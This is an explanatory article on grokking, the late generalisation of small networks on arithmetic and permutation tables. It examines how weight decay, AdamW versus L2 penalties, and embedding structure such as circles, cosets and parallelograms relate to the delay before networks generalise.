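# Weight Decay, Embedding Structure and the Speed of Grokking

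## Grokking, weight decay and embeddings explained

Grokking is late generalisation in a neural network. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly, while its accuracy on unseen examples stays low. Training then continues with little visible change, often for ten times as long or far longer, before accuracy on the unseen examples also climbs to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small networks learning arithmetic tables and named it in *Grokking*.

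Researchers have since repeatedly found that networks usually generalise sooner with weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. They have also found that at about the time a network generalises, its embeddings, the learned vectors that stand for its input symbols, fall into an orderly arrangement such as a line or a circle. Researchers disagree about how these findings relate to each other and to the delay in generalisation.

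### A table with missing cells

Most of the experiments use tasks based on a binary operation, a rule that takes two inputs and returns one output. The results fill a square table. A common choice is addition modulo 97, which adds two numbers and subtracts 97 if the total is 97 or more, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The inputs run from 0 to 96, so the table has 97² = 9,409 cells, each holding one of 97 possible answers.

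The experimenter picks some cells at random for training and holds out the rest. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained on 1,882 cells, a fifth of the table, and tested on the other 7,527. Power and colleagues compare filling in the held-out cells to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

The task is harder than it looks because the network receives 97 arbitrary symbols rather than numbers. The symbol for 5 has no digits or size, and nothing marks it as the neighbour of 6. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same table with the symbols renamed, so the two tasks are identical to a network. Any number line or clock face that later appears inside the network must therefore come from the pattern of filled cells in the table, which is why researchers are so interested in the embeddings.

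### From symbols to scores

The smallest network in Manir and Rupa's study stores a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 97 symbols. The embeddings start out random and are adjusted during training. For a given cell, the network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum through two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. A last matrix turns the result into 97 raw scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the symbol with the largest logit. Everything after the embeddings is the decoder. (In "decoder-only transformer", the word refers to a type of architecture instead.) Power and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its decoder is more elaborate, but it also turns embeddings into logits.

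Training needs a measure of error. A function called softmax first converts the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is then the average of −log p over the training cells, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of log 97, about 4.57. One that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01.

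Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while the loss also depends on how far the correct logit exceeds the others. The loss can therefore keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, and the easiest way to lower it is to scale up the logits by making the weights larger. Because the loss would reach zero only if the gap between logits were infinite, this upward pressure on the weights fades but never quite stops. Weight decay counteracts it by shrinking the weights.

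The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, is the usual measure of how large the weights are. Some papers report the squared norm instead. Halving every weight halves the norm and cuts the squared norm to a quarter. Manir and Rupa's small network has about 180,000 weights, including embeddings. That is nearly 100 for every training cell, which gives the network ample room to store the training answers one by one.

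### AdamW and the L2 penalty

At each training step an optimiser computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages remember. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move by similar amounts. AdamW adds weight decay of strength λ as a separate term:

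θ ← θ − ηλθ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from PyTorch, a standard software library, shrinks the weights first and then takes the gradient step, with the same result.

L2 regularization, an older method, adds (λ/2) times the squared weight norm to the loss, which adds λθ to the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the update becomes θ − η(g + λθ). This is the same as weight decay, which shrinks each weight by the fraction ηλ and then takes the ordinary step, so many people use the two names interchangeably.

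*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, showed that an L2 penalty is not equivalent to weight decay under Adam. The penalty's gradient enters both of Adam's running averages, and Adam then divides it by √v̂ along with the loss gradient, so a weight with a history of large gradients shrinks less than it would under true weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of penalty strength makes an adaptive optimiser such as Adam reproduce true weight decay. For example, if the loss contributes no gradient to a weight, the weight's whole gradient under an L2 penalty is λθ, so λ appears in both m̂ and √v̂ and cancels. The weight then moves towards zero at the same pace whether λ is 1 or 0.0001, whereas under AdamW the pace is proportional to λ.

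So the same λ can mean very different amounts of shrinking in different grokking papers. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 using Adam with an L2 penalty, and found that AdamW generally needed about 1,000 times the λ to give similar results. Typical gradients of around 0.001 would produce this factor, since the L2 penalty shrinks a weight at a rate of roughly ηλ/√v̂.

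Momentum, a running average of gradients that many experimenters add to plain gradient descent, has a similar but milder effect. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) proved for linear models that an L2 penalty shrinks the weights 1/(1 − β) times as fast as separate decay does in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. With the common momentum setting β = 0.9, this is ten times as fast.

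The definition of λ also varies. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula shrinks each weight by the fraction λ per step, without multiplying by the base learning rate, so λ = 1 would reduce every weight to zero in one step. The grokking papers that use λ = 1 follow the PyTorch convention, in which the fraction is ηλ.

### How long a weight takes to halve

Power and colleagues ran most of their experiments with AdamW at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. A weight that receives no gradient from the loss then loses 0.1% of its size per step. After n steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of it remains, so it halves after

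n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ηλ) ≈ 0.693 / (ηλ)

steps, which comes to 693. With λ = 0.1, a typical value for training language models according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the same weight needs about 6,930 steps. PyTorch's default is weaker still, at 0.01.

| λ (with η = 0.001) | Loss per step | Steps to halve | Left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 693 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | about 6,930 | 37% |
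| 0.01 | 0.001% | about 69,300 | 90% |

λ = 1 is therefore very strong weight decay by ordinary standards. Within 10,000 steps, it shrinks to nearly zero any weight that the training data do not maintain.

Weights that the loss does act on settle at a size where the gradient updates balance the decay. If the gradient pushes a weight steadily in one direction, m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 and the weight grows by about η per step, while decay removes ηλ times its size. The two cancel when the weight reaches about 1/λ, which is 1 for λ = 1 and 10 for λ = 0.1. An experiment that varies λ therefore changes both how fast unused weights vanish and how large the others can become.

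The halving time also lets us compare different set-ups. Manir and Rupa trained their small network by gradient descent with momentum 0.9, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.002. At those settings, separate decay would halve an idle weight in about 34,700 steps, while an L2 penalty would halve it in about 3,470 by Kim's formula. Their λ is 500 times smaller than Power and colleagues', but it may shrink weights only five times more slowly.

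### Measuring the delay

The time to fit is the first training step at which training accuracy reaches a high threshold, usually 99%. The time to generalise is the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches the same threshold, and the delay is the difference between the two. In one of Manir and Rupa's runs, the network had fitted its training cells by step 1,000 and passed 99% on the held-out cells at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps.

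For thousands of steps in between, held-out accuracy stayed at about 20%. Manir and Rupa describe this as near chance, although guessing among 97 answers would succeed only 1% of the time. The higher accuracy is probably due to symmetry. Their network adds the two embeddings, so it must give the same answer for 5 + 8 as for 8 + 5. About one held-out cell in five has its mirror image in the training set, and the network gets those cells right without having learned anything about addition.

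Chance also plays a large part in the delay. Manir and Rupa trained the same network from five random starting points. The delays were 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth run had still not generalised when training ended at step 400,000. They report a mean of 72,000 steps over the four runs that generalised, which is far from any of the four delays. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, include failed runs by defining the time as infinite when a run never reaches the threshold. By that definition, the median delay of the five runs is 32,000 steps. Because delays vary this much, a claim that some change makes grokking twice as fast needs many runs to support it.

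A threshold can also make a gradual change look sudden. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reporting continuous quantities such as cross-entropy and weight norms alongside accuracy.

### Three meanings of "faster"

When a paper reports that weight decay accelerates grokking, this can mean either that the network generalises in fewer steps from the start of training or that the delay between fitting the training data and generalising is shorter. These two measures can disagree. Suppose a change to the run above, which had a 32,000-step delay, made the network fit at step 20,000 and generalise at step 40,000. The delay would fall by more than a third, but the network would generalise 7,000 steps later. Strong weight decay can have a similar effect because it also hinders fitting. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and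 colleagues (2023) found on a small artificial task that enough weight decay made training and held-out loss fall together, leaving no delay to measure, and that even more stopped the network from learning anything.

The word can also refer to how much of the table the network needs as training data to generalise within a fixed number of steps. Power and colleagues' best-known result on weight decay is of this type. With a limit of 100,000 steps, the network needed fewer than half as many examples with weight decay as with most of the other changes they tried.

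Power and colleagues found that when training sets were around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by between five and eight, and a method that halved the time would offset the loss of only about two percentage points of data. If the rate is similar elsewhere, halving the data requirement implies far fewer steps, but that is an extrapolation, and a measured time is better evidence.

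### Why the delay was a surprise

When a network is more accurate on its training examples than on held-out ones, engineers usually conclude that it is overfitting. They assume it has memorized the examples, including their accidental features, and that more training will only reinforce this, so they normally stop. A network with 180,000 weights that is perfect on its 1,882 training examples and poor on everything else looks like a clear case. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the OpenAI researchers came across grokking because they had accidentally left networks training for much longer than usual.

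It is also unclear what reorganises the weights so late in training, since the loss and its gradient are both close to zero once the network fits its training data. Weight decay is an obvious candidate because it shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, however small the loss.

It is an open question how shrinking the weights contributes to grokking. The shrinking alone may explain the delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a memorising solution needs large weights and a generalising one needs small weights, and that the delay is the time decay takes to get from one to the other. The delay should then be proportional to 1/(ηλ), as the halving time is.

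Alternatively, the embeddings may matter most, and weight decay may help by putting them in order. Ziming Liu and colleagues argued this in 2022. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, they scored how closely the embeddings matched an ideal geometric pattern from zero to one, and found that low scores went with memorising and high scores with generalising. However, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network that ended up memorising even though its embeddings had become periodic, and they point to other networks that add correctly with less circular embeddings.

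Grokking may also have causes that involve neither weight decay nor embeddings. Gning and Dohmatob analysed a simple model in which one weak feature gives the right answer and hundreds of others are noise. The model quickly fits its training data using the noise but learns the weak feature slowly, so it generalises late even when λ is zero.

Ordinary training runs cannot show whether small weights or ordered embeddings cause the network to generalise, because the two can change together. The embeddings are themselves weights, so AdamW shrinks them while it may also be ordering them. Separating the two effects requires changing one while holding the other fixed. If small weights are the cause, setting the weight norm by hand should change the time to generalise, even without weight decay. A network that starts with ordered embeddings should generalise with little delay if the ordering is the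 cause, even while its other weights stay large.

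## The first experiments: division modulo 97 and permutations of five objects

Grokking came out of an attempt by Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI to find out how many sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). Their models memorised the sums and failed on new ones, until they accidentally left some runs going for days rather than hours. According to Quanta Magazine, team leader Alethea Power told a conference in 2022 that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training. This question about data also shaped the 2022 paper, which compares tasks or training methods by how much of a table the network needs rather than how many steps it takes.

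### A small transformer and twelve tables

Power and colleagues wrote each cell of a table as a sequence of five symbols: the first input, the operation, the second input, an equals sign and the answer. They computed the loss only on the answer. Their transformer had two layers, four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers, with about 400,000 weights excluding the embeddings. At the equals sign, an attention head can take a weighted average of the vectors for the earlier symbols, which combines information from the two inputs before the network scores the possible answers.

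Most runs used the AdamW settings described earlier, computed each gradient from a batch of at most 512 training cells, and stopped after 100,000 steps. With these settings the team tried twelve operations, nine modulo 97 and three on permutations. Operations that ignore the order of the inputs, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less data than similar operations in which order matters, such as x − y. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount, as one would expect, since division of non-zero numbers modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

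The network also learned a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, so the operation need not be a single formula. But on x³ + xy² + y it memorised the training cells and never generalised, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Strong weight decay evidently does not guarantee generalisation within the steps allowed.

### A million steps of division

Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Division by zero is impossible, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. Power and colleagues trained on half of them in their best-known run.

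Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. With batches of 512, the network would by then have seen every training cell about 110,000 times. The paper says held-out accuracy first rose above chance after 1,000 times as many steps as fitting the training data took, but its own step counts match that ratio better at the end of the rise than at the start.

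The climb looks abrupt in the published graph because the time axis is logarithmic, but it took up most of the training steps. The held-out loss changed long before the accuracy did. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, as the network put less and less probability on the right answers, and then fell. During the rise, anyone monitoring the loss would have seen evidence that further training was doing harm.

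The division run that became the most famous example of grokking used no weight decay. Power and colleagues trained it with plain Adam and raised the limit to a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The run shows that a network can grok without weight decay, but its very long delay is not typical of the λ = 1 setting used in most of the paper. The team did not plot a matching run with weight decay, so we cannot tell from their graph how many steps weight decay would have saved.

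The delay also depended on the amount of data. For every operation, it was typically long when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalise in the time allowed. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out cells rose closer together in time.

### Shuffling five objects

For closer study the team turned to S₅, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The inputs are two permutations, and the answer is the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The table has 120² = 14,400 cells. The task is still a standard test. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trains networks on it, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses it as a control task whose structure, unlike that of modular addition, is not a circle.

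The order in which permutations are applied matters. If five cards start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two and then the second and third gives BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. A network therefore cannot get a held-out cell right just by copying the answer from the mirror-image cell, as it can in an addition table.

Power and colleagues measured how the time to generalise on S₅ depends on the size of the training set. They took the median of seven runs at each size and allowed up to 500,000 steps. The 40–50% rise in time per percentage point of data removed, quoted earlier, comes from these runs, where one percentage point is 144 cells. The time to fit stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell as the training set shrank, presumably because there was less to memorise. The delay between fitting and generalising therefore grew because generalisation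 came later.

Within this range, a network trained on less data took longer to train but still reached 100% accuracy, whereas less data ordinarily makes a network less accurate. The team saw a similar exponential rise in training time on every task for which they could get the network to generalise.

### Nine training methods compared

The evidence on weight decay also comes from S₅. Power and colleagues trained the network in nine ways on various fractions of the table, with three runs for each, and recorded the best held-out accuracy within 100,000 steps. Plain Adam with no weight decay was the baseline. Two variants changed its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 or 0.003. A third computed the exact gradient from the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, and a fourth added random noise to those exact updates. The team also tried adding noise to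 the weights, and dropout, which set a random 10% of the network's internal values to zero at each step.

The remaining two used AdamW with λ = 1. One was ordinary weight decay. The other pulled each weight towards its starting value θ₀ instead of towards zero:

θ ← θ − ηλ(θ − θ₀) − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Ordinary weight decay worked best. With it, the network needed fewer than half as many examples to generalise as with most of the alternatives. Decay towards the starting values also helped, but less. Noise in the updates or the weights helped too, and the learning rate had to be within a range of about one order of magnitude. When trained on enough of the table, the network generalised to some extent even with exact gradients and no added noise, so none of these aids is strictly necessary.

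The result for decay towards the starting values helps show whether small weights cause generalisation. If weight decay helped only by bringing weights close to zero, pulling them towards random non-zero values should help much less. Power and colleagues concluded that the suitability of near-zero weights explains part of the advantage, but not all of it. One possible explanation for the rest is that both kinds of decay erase whatever the network has stored in weights that the training data do not maintain. With λ = 1, a weight that receives no gradient loses half its distance from θ₀ in 693 steps, just as it would lose half its size under ordinary decay. But the starting weights are not large, so a pull towards them also limits how far the weight norm can grow, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the erasure.

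The comparison probably overstates weight decay's advantage somewhat. The team had tuned their usual settings, including λ = 1, partly on S₅, but they report only one strength each for dropout and weight noise. Better tuning of those two methods might have narrowed the gap.

The experiment compared how much data each method needed to generalise within the step limit, not how quickly it generalised. A run that generalised at step 5,000 therefore counts the same as one that only just met the limit, and a run that would have generalised at step 110,000 counts the same as one that never would. All nine methods fitted the training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so slow fitting cannot account for the differences. The experiment did not measure whether weight decay made generalisation come sooner, though that is a natural inference. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), which did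 measure timing, networks that learned addition and multiplication together from half the data passed 90% held-out accuracy on addition after about 13,000 steps with λ = 1 and about 98,000 with λ = 0.1.

### Flat regions and wrong answers

Power and colleagues conjectured that noise helped because it pushes the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that solutions there generalise better. This could also explain how a network can grok without weight decay, since small batches make every gradient noisy.

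As a preliminary test, they trained many networks on S₅ from different random starting points and stopped when about half had reached high held-out accuracy. They then estimated the sharpness of each solution, which is roughly how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Sharper solutions tended to have lower held-out accuracy, with a strong rank correlation of −0.80. But each network was measured only once, at the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether flatness leads to generalisation or the solution that generalises simply happens to be flat.

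Another experiment tested how much the network could memorise. The team replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training cells with answers from other cells. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, in about the same time as before. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation, while larger numbers narrowed the range of training-set sizes at which it occurred. The network evidently had plenty of spare capacity for memorising, so it was not forced to generalise.

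A network that reached 100% "at some point" may not have kept the thousand exceptions after it generalised, so the result does not show that it can follow the rule and remember them at the same time. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment at the University of Maryland in which a simple network first memorised corrupted answers, then gave the correct ones once it had grokked.

### Circles and cosets

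Two plots by Power and colleagues first linked grokking to orderly embeddings. They took the last matrix of a trained network, which holds one vector for each possible answer, and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The paper calls these output vectors symbol embeddings, but they are not the embeddings that represent the network's inputs.

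For modular addition, the plot showed the numbers arranged in a ring, with neighbours differing by 8 rather than 1. This order works just as well for the network because 8 and 97 have no common factor, so repeatedly adding 8 visits all 97 numbers before returning to the start.

The vectors for S₅ formed clusters with a precise mathematical meaning. If the five objects are placed at the corners of a regular pentagon, ten of the 120 permutations rotate or reflect the pentagon. Combining any two of these gives one of the ten, so they form what is called a subgroup. Combining all ten with a fixed permutation outside the subgroup gives ten new ones, called a coset, and in this way the 120 permutations divide into 12 sets of ten. Every cluster in the plot was a coset of this subgroup, or of the same subgroup with the objects relabelled.

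Power and colleagues say that the structure is clearer in networks trained with weight decay, but they judged this by eye. They found clear structure in "some networks", gave no score for it, and published one plot per task. t-SNE can also exaggerate clusters, since it preserves close neighbours at the expense of larger distances. The plots show networks after training, so they cannot show whether the structure appeared before, during or after the rise in held-out accuracy.

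Later measurements confirmed that the structure found for permutations is real. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 simpler networks on S₅ and measured how much each internal unit's response varied among permutations in the same coset. In one unit, the ratio of this variation to the overall variation fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to below 0.00001 at step 130,000. In a typical network, the median ratio fell sharply as the held-out loss became small, so the structure emerged around the time the network generalised. The networks also relied on this structure for their answers. Removing the units whose responses had not become nearly constant within cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, while removing those with the most constant responses harmed performance most.

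How the networks use this order is less certain. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had studied the same kind of network and found that its vectors for the 120 permutations used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions. They argued that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of that multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. In their account, the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to, and enough of these memberships identify a single permutation.

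## A toy adding network whose embeddings form parallelograms

Power and colleagues plotted their networks' vectors only after training and judged by eye how orderly they were. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied the same kind of order in a network small enough to analyse on paper. They showed why a certain arrangement of the embeddings lets a network answer held-out sums, and calculated how much training data is needed to produce it. They then varied learning rates and weight decay to see when the arrangement appears.

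### Adding first, decoding second

The task is ordinary addition, without the wrap-around of modular arithmetic. If the symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 9, the answers run from 0 to 18. The network looks up the embeddings Eᵢ and Eⱼ of the two inputs, adds them, and passes the total to a decoder with two hidden layers:

output = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

The order of the inputs doesn't affect the sum, so the team counted 5 + 8 and 8 + 5 as one pair, which gives 55 pairs for ten symbols. In most of these experiments each embedding was a single number, so the symbols were points on a line, initially in random order. The task had two versions. In the version the team called regression, the decoder had to reproduce a fixed random vector Y for each possible answer. In classification, it chose among the answers using logits. Neither version encodes the fact that the answer 14 is next to 15.

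Adding the embeddings does not by itself solve the task, because the embeddings start out random and E₅ + E₉ initially has no connection with 14. The design also suits other operations, such as multiplication. Since xy = exp(ln x + ln y), a network could store logarithms as embeddings, and the decoder could compute the exponential.

### How a parallelogram carries an answer

Liu and colleagues say that the pairs (i, j) and (m, n) form a parallelogram when

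Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ

The line from Eᵢ to Eⱼ then has the same midpoint as the line from Eₘ to Eₙ, so in two dimensions the two lines are the diagonals of a parallelogram. When embeddings are single numbers, the parallelogram collapses onto a line, but the equation is the same.

Suppose the network has fitted the training pair (m, n) exactly, and the held-out pair (i, j) has the same sum. If the two pairs form a parallelogram, then

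Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) = Dec(Eₘ + Eₙ), because the decoder receives the same input,

= Yₘ₊ₙ = Yᵢ₊ⱼ, because the network has fitted (m, n) and the sums are equal.

A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will get 5 + 9 right as soon as E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈. The decoder then receives the same input for both pairs, so it gives the same output, even if it hasn't learned a general rule for addition.

Training can create parallelograms because many training pairs share an answer. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder must produce the same output for both. If the decoder always maps different inputs to different outputs, this requires E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉. Real decoders, however, can learn to map different inputs to the same answer. A network that does this for every training pair has memorised the table, and its embeddings can stay disordered.

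### Four symbols on a line

A table for the symbols 0 to 3 has ten pairs. Suppose the network trains on five of them: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2. The first two both make 2 and the next two both make 3, so a decoder without the way out forces

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁

E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂

The first equation rearranges to E₂ − E₁ = E₁ − E₀, and the second to E₃ − E₂ = E₁ − E₀. The embeddings are therefore evenly spaced along a line, Eₖ = s + kd, with any starting point s and any gap d. Then E₁ + E₃ = 2s + 4d = 2E₂, so the held-out pair 1 + 3 gives the decoder the same input as 2 + 2. The decoder has already learned to output 4 for that input, so the network gets 1 + 3 right.

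Without 0 + 3 in the training set, the second equation disappears. The symbol 3 then occurs in no training pair, so E₃ can be anywhere and the network can answer 1 + 3 correctly only by luck.

Even with all five training pairs, the network cannot learn to add the other four held-out pairs. These are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3, whose sums (0, 1, 5 and 6) never occur in training. The network puts these sums in the right places on the line, but the decoder has not been trained at those places, and it cannot infer the target vectors because they are arbitrary. Even with perfectly ordered embeddings, the network is guaranteed to get only six of the ten pairs right.

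### Scoring the embeddings

Liu and colleagues measure how ordered the embeddings are by counting the parallelograms among pairs with equal sums, allowing a small numerical error, and dividing by the number that perfectly ordered embeddings would form. They call the result the representation quality index. Four symbols allow three parallelograms and ten symbols allow 70. Embeddings evenly spaced along a line score 1, while random embeddings almost always score 0. In one example with eleven symbols and two-dimensional embeddings, a network that had memorised the training pairs scored 0.0 and got 10% of held-out pairs right. A network that had generalised scored 0.6 and got 90% right.

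The team also used the parallelograms to predict accuracy. They counted as correct every training pair and each held-out pair that formed a parallelogram with a training pair of the same sum, then divided the total by the number of pairs in the table. They trained networks with ten symbols and single-number embeddings on different fractions of the table, and the predicted accuracy closely matched the measured accuracy.

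Part of this match is automatic, because both accuracies cover the whole table, including the training pairs. The prediction counts those pairs as correct, and the network nearly always gets them right. Comparing only held-out pairs would have been a harder test. The prediction also uses the trained embeddings, so it can account for a network's accuracy only after training.

The match does not hold for every network. A network with many dimensions can line its numbers up along one of them and leave the rest random. The index is then close to 0, but the network may still generalise well if its decoder ignores the random dimensions. The team also tested S₃, the six permutations of three objects, using 3 × 3 matrices as embeddings and multiplying them instead of adding. The predicted accuracy was only a lower bound in that test, so some networks must have answered held-out cells correctly in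 a way that the parallelograms do not explain.

### How much data fixes the line

To study how order develops during training, Liu and colleagues borrowed a method from physics. An effective theory replaces a complicated system with a simpler one that shows the same broad behaviour. Theirs leaves out the decoder and treats the embeddings, after recentring and rescaling them, as if they moved downhill on an effective loss:

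ℓ = (1/Z) × average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|², where Z = Σₖ |Eₖ|²

The average runs over all the parallelograms that the training data require. Each one acts like a spring that pulls two sums together. Dividing by Z keeps the embeddings from satisfying every equation by shrinking to zero, and the team proved that Z stays constant as the embeddings move.

The ten symbols have ten positions. The starting point and the size of the gap between neighbors are always free, so the training data must supply eight independent equations to make the gaps equal. The five pairs that sum to 8 and the five that sum to 9 are enough. A network trained on only those ten pairs would have evenly spaced embeddings, but it would have seen only two answers. Random pairs are less efficient because a pair contributes an equation only if another training pair has the same sum, and some equations follow from others.

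The team calculated how likely a random training set is to fix the line, and found that the probability rises steeply when the set contains about 40% of the table, or 22 of the 55 pairs. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 changed abruptly at about the same fraction, and some runs had not reached that index after 10,000 steps.

The 40% figure applies to ten symbols. For S₃, the change came at about 50%. Larger addition tables should need a smaller fraction, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of symbols, while the number of positions to determine grows only linearly.

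The theory also gives a time scale. Any deviation from the line can be split into separate patterns, each of which fades exponentially at its own rate. The rates are the eigenvalues κ₁ ≤ κ₂ ≤ κ₃ ≤ … of the matrix of second derivatives of the effective loss. The first two are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no equation. The third belongs to the most persistent deviation, which shrinks to 37% of its size in

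n = 1 / (ηκ₃)

steps, where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. If the data leave anything else free, κ₃ is zero and the line never forms. In the four-symbol example, with the embeddings scaled to unit variance, κ₃ is about 0.69, which gives about 1,450 steps at η = 0.001. Without 0 + 3 it is zero.

Above the critical fraction, κ₃ tends to rise as the training set grows, so the theory reproduces the earlier finding that networks trained on less data generalise later. The numerical agreement is loose. In the team's ten-symbol example, the embeddings took about three times n to settle on the line. The graph comparing theory with trained networks uses 1/(2ηκ₃), half the value given in the text.

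The effective theory can leave weight decay out of this formula because it does not model the decoder. If the theory were complete, the time to generalise would depend on the training data and the embeddings' learning rate, and a network with ample data would order its embeddings promptly even without weight decay (λ = 0).

### A race between embeddings and decoder

In a real network the decoder is also trained, and it can learn to map separate points to the right answers. The training loss is then small, so training puts little pressure on the embeddings to bring those points together.

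Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, worked out this race for two embeddings that ought to coincide and a decoder that is a simple linear function. In one dimension, let x be half the distance between the embeddings and a the decoder's sensitivity to that distance. With learning rate ηₓ for the embeddings and ηₐ for the decoder, training gives

dx/dt = −ηₓ a² x

da/dt = −2ηₐ x² a

The network can fit the data by letting either x or a fall to zero. If x does, the embeddings merge and the network has learned the structure. If a does, the decoder stops responding to the difference between the embeddings, and they stay apart. The quantity a²/(2ηₐ) − x²/ηₓ stays constant during training, so the embeddings merge if it starts positive and stay apart if it starts negative. For instance, if a and x both start at 1, the embeddings merge only if their learning rate is more than twice the decoder's.

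The boundary between generalising and memorising should therefore lie at a fixed ratio of the two learning rates. Baek and colleagues found such a boundary in networks trained to predict whether a relation, such as "greater than" or "equal modulo 3", held between two of 30 elements. They also varied the depth of the decoder. Networks whose decoder was too shallow could not fit even the training data, and those whose decoder was too deep memorised it.

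Liu and colleagues included weight decay on the decoder in their 2022 version of these equations. This decay makes *a* shrink faster, which weakens the force between the embeddings and so hinders their ordering in this two-point model. A full decoder also has to distinguish many answers, which keeps its weights from shrinking to zero, so the effect of decay on a whole network has to be tested by experiment.

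### Four phases of learning

Liu and colleagues trained toy networks across a grid of settings and sorted the runs into four phases according to whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% | Held-out accuracy passes 90% | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
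| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

The addition networks trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, far more than the critical fraction, so lack of data cannot explain the failures. The team first varied the two learning rates. Networks with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorised, as expected from the race between the two. Those with a very slow decoder and fast embeddings generalised, but slowly, because the decoder itself took a long time to train. Networks did best when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder.

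The team then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001, used no weight decay on them, and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. They tried decay strengths from 0 to 10 for regression and from 0 to 20 for classification. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the network memorised with little decay and could not fit even the training data with strong decay. Comprehension occurred at other settings, and grokking occurred in a band between comprehension and memorisation. The team found the same arrangement for both versions of addition and for S₃, and concluded that grokking is a symptom of badly chosen settings.

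The definitions partly determine where the grokking band lies. If the delay lengthens gradually from one setting to the next, it must pass through the grokking range, from 1,000 steps up to the limit, before a run counts as memorisation. Some runs labelled as memorisation might have generalised after step 100,000.

Later diagrams agree only in part. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 23 at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, applying the decay to the whole network as an L2 penalty. They too found that networks memorised at weak decay, grokked at intermediate decay and failed to fit at strong decay. At weak decay, the product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) was roughly constant along the boundary between memorisation and grokking.

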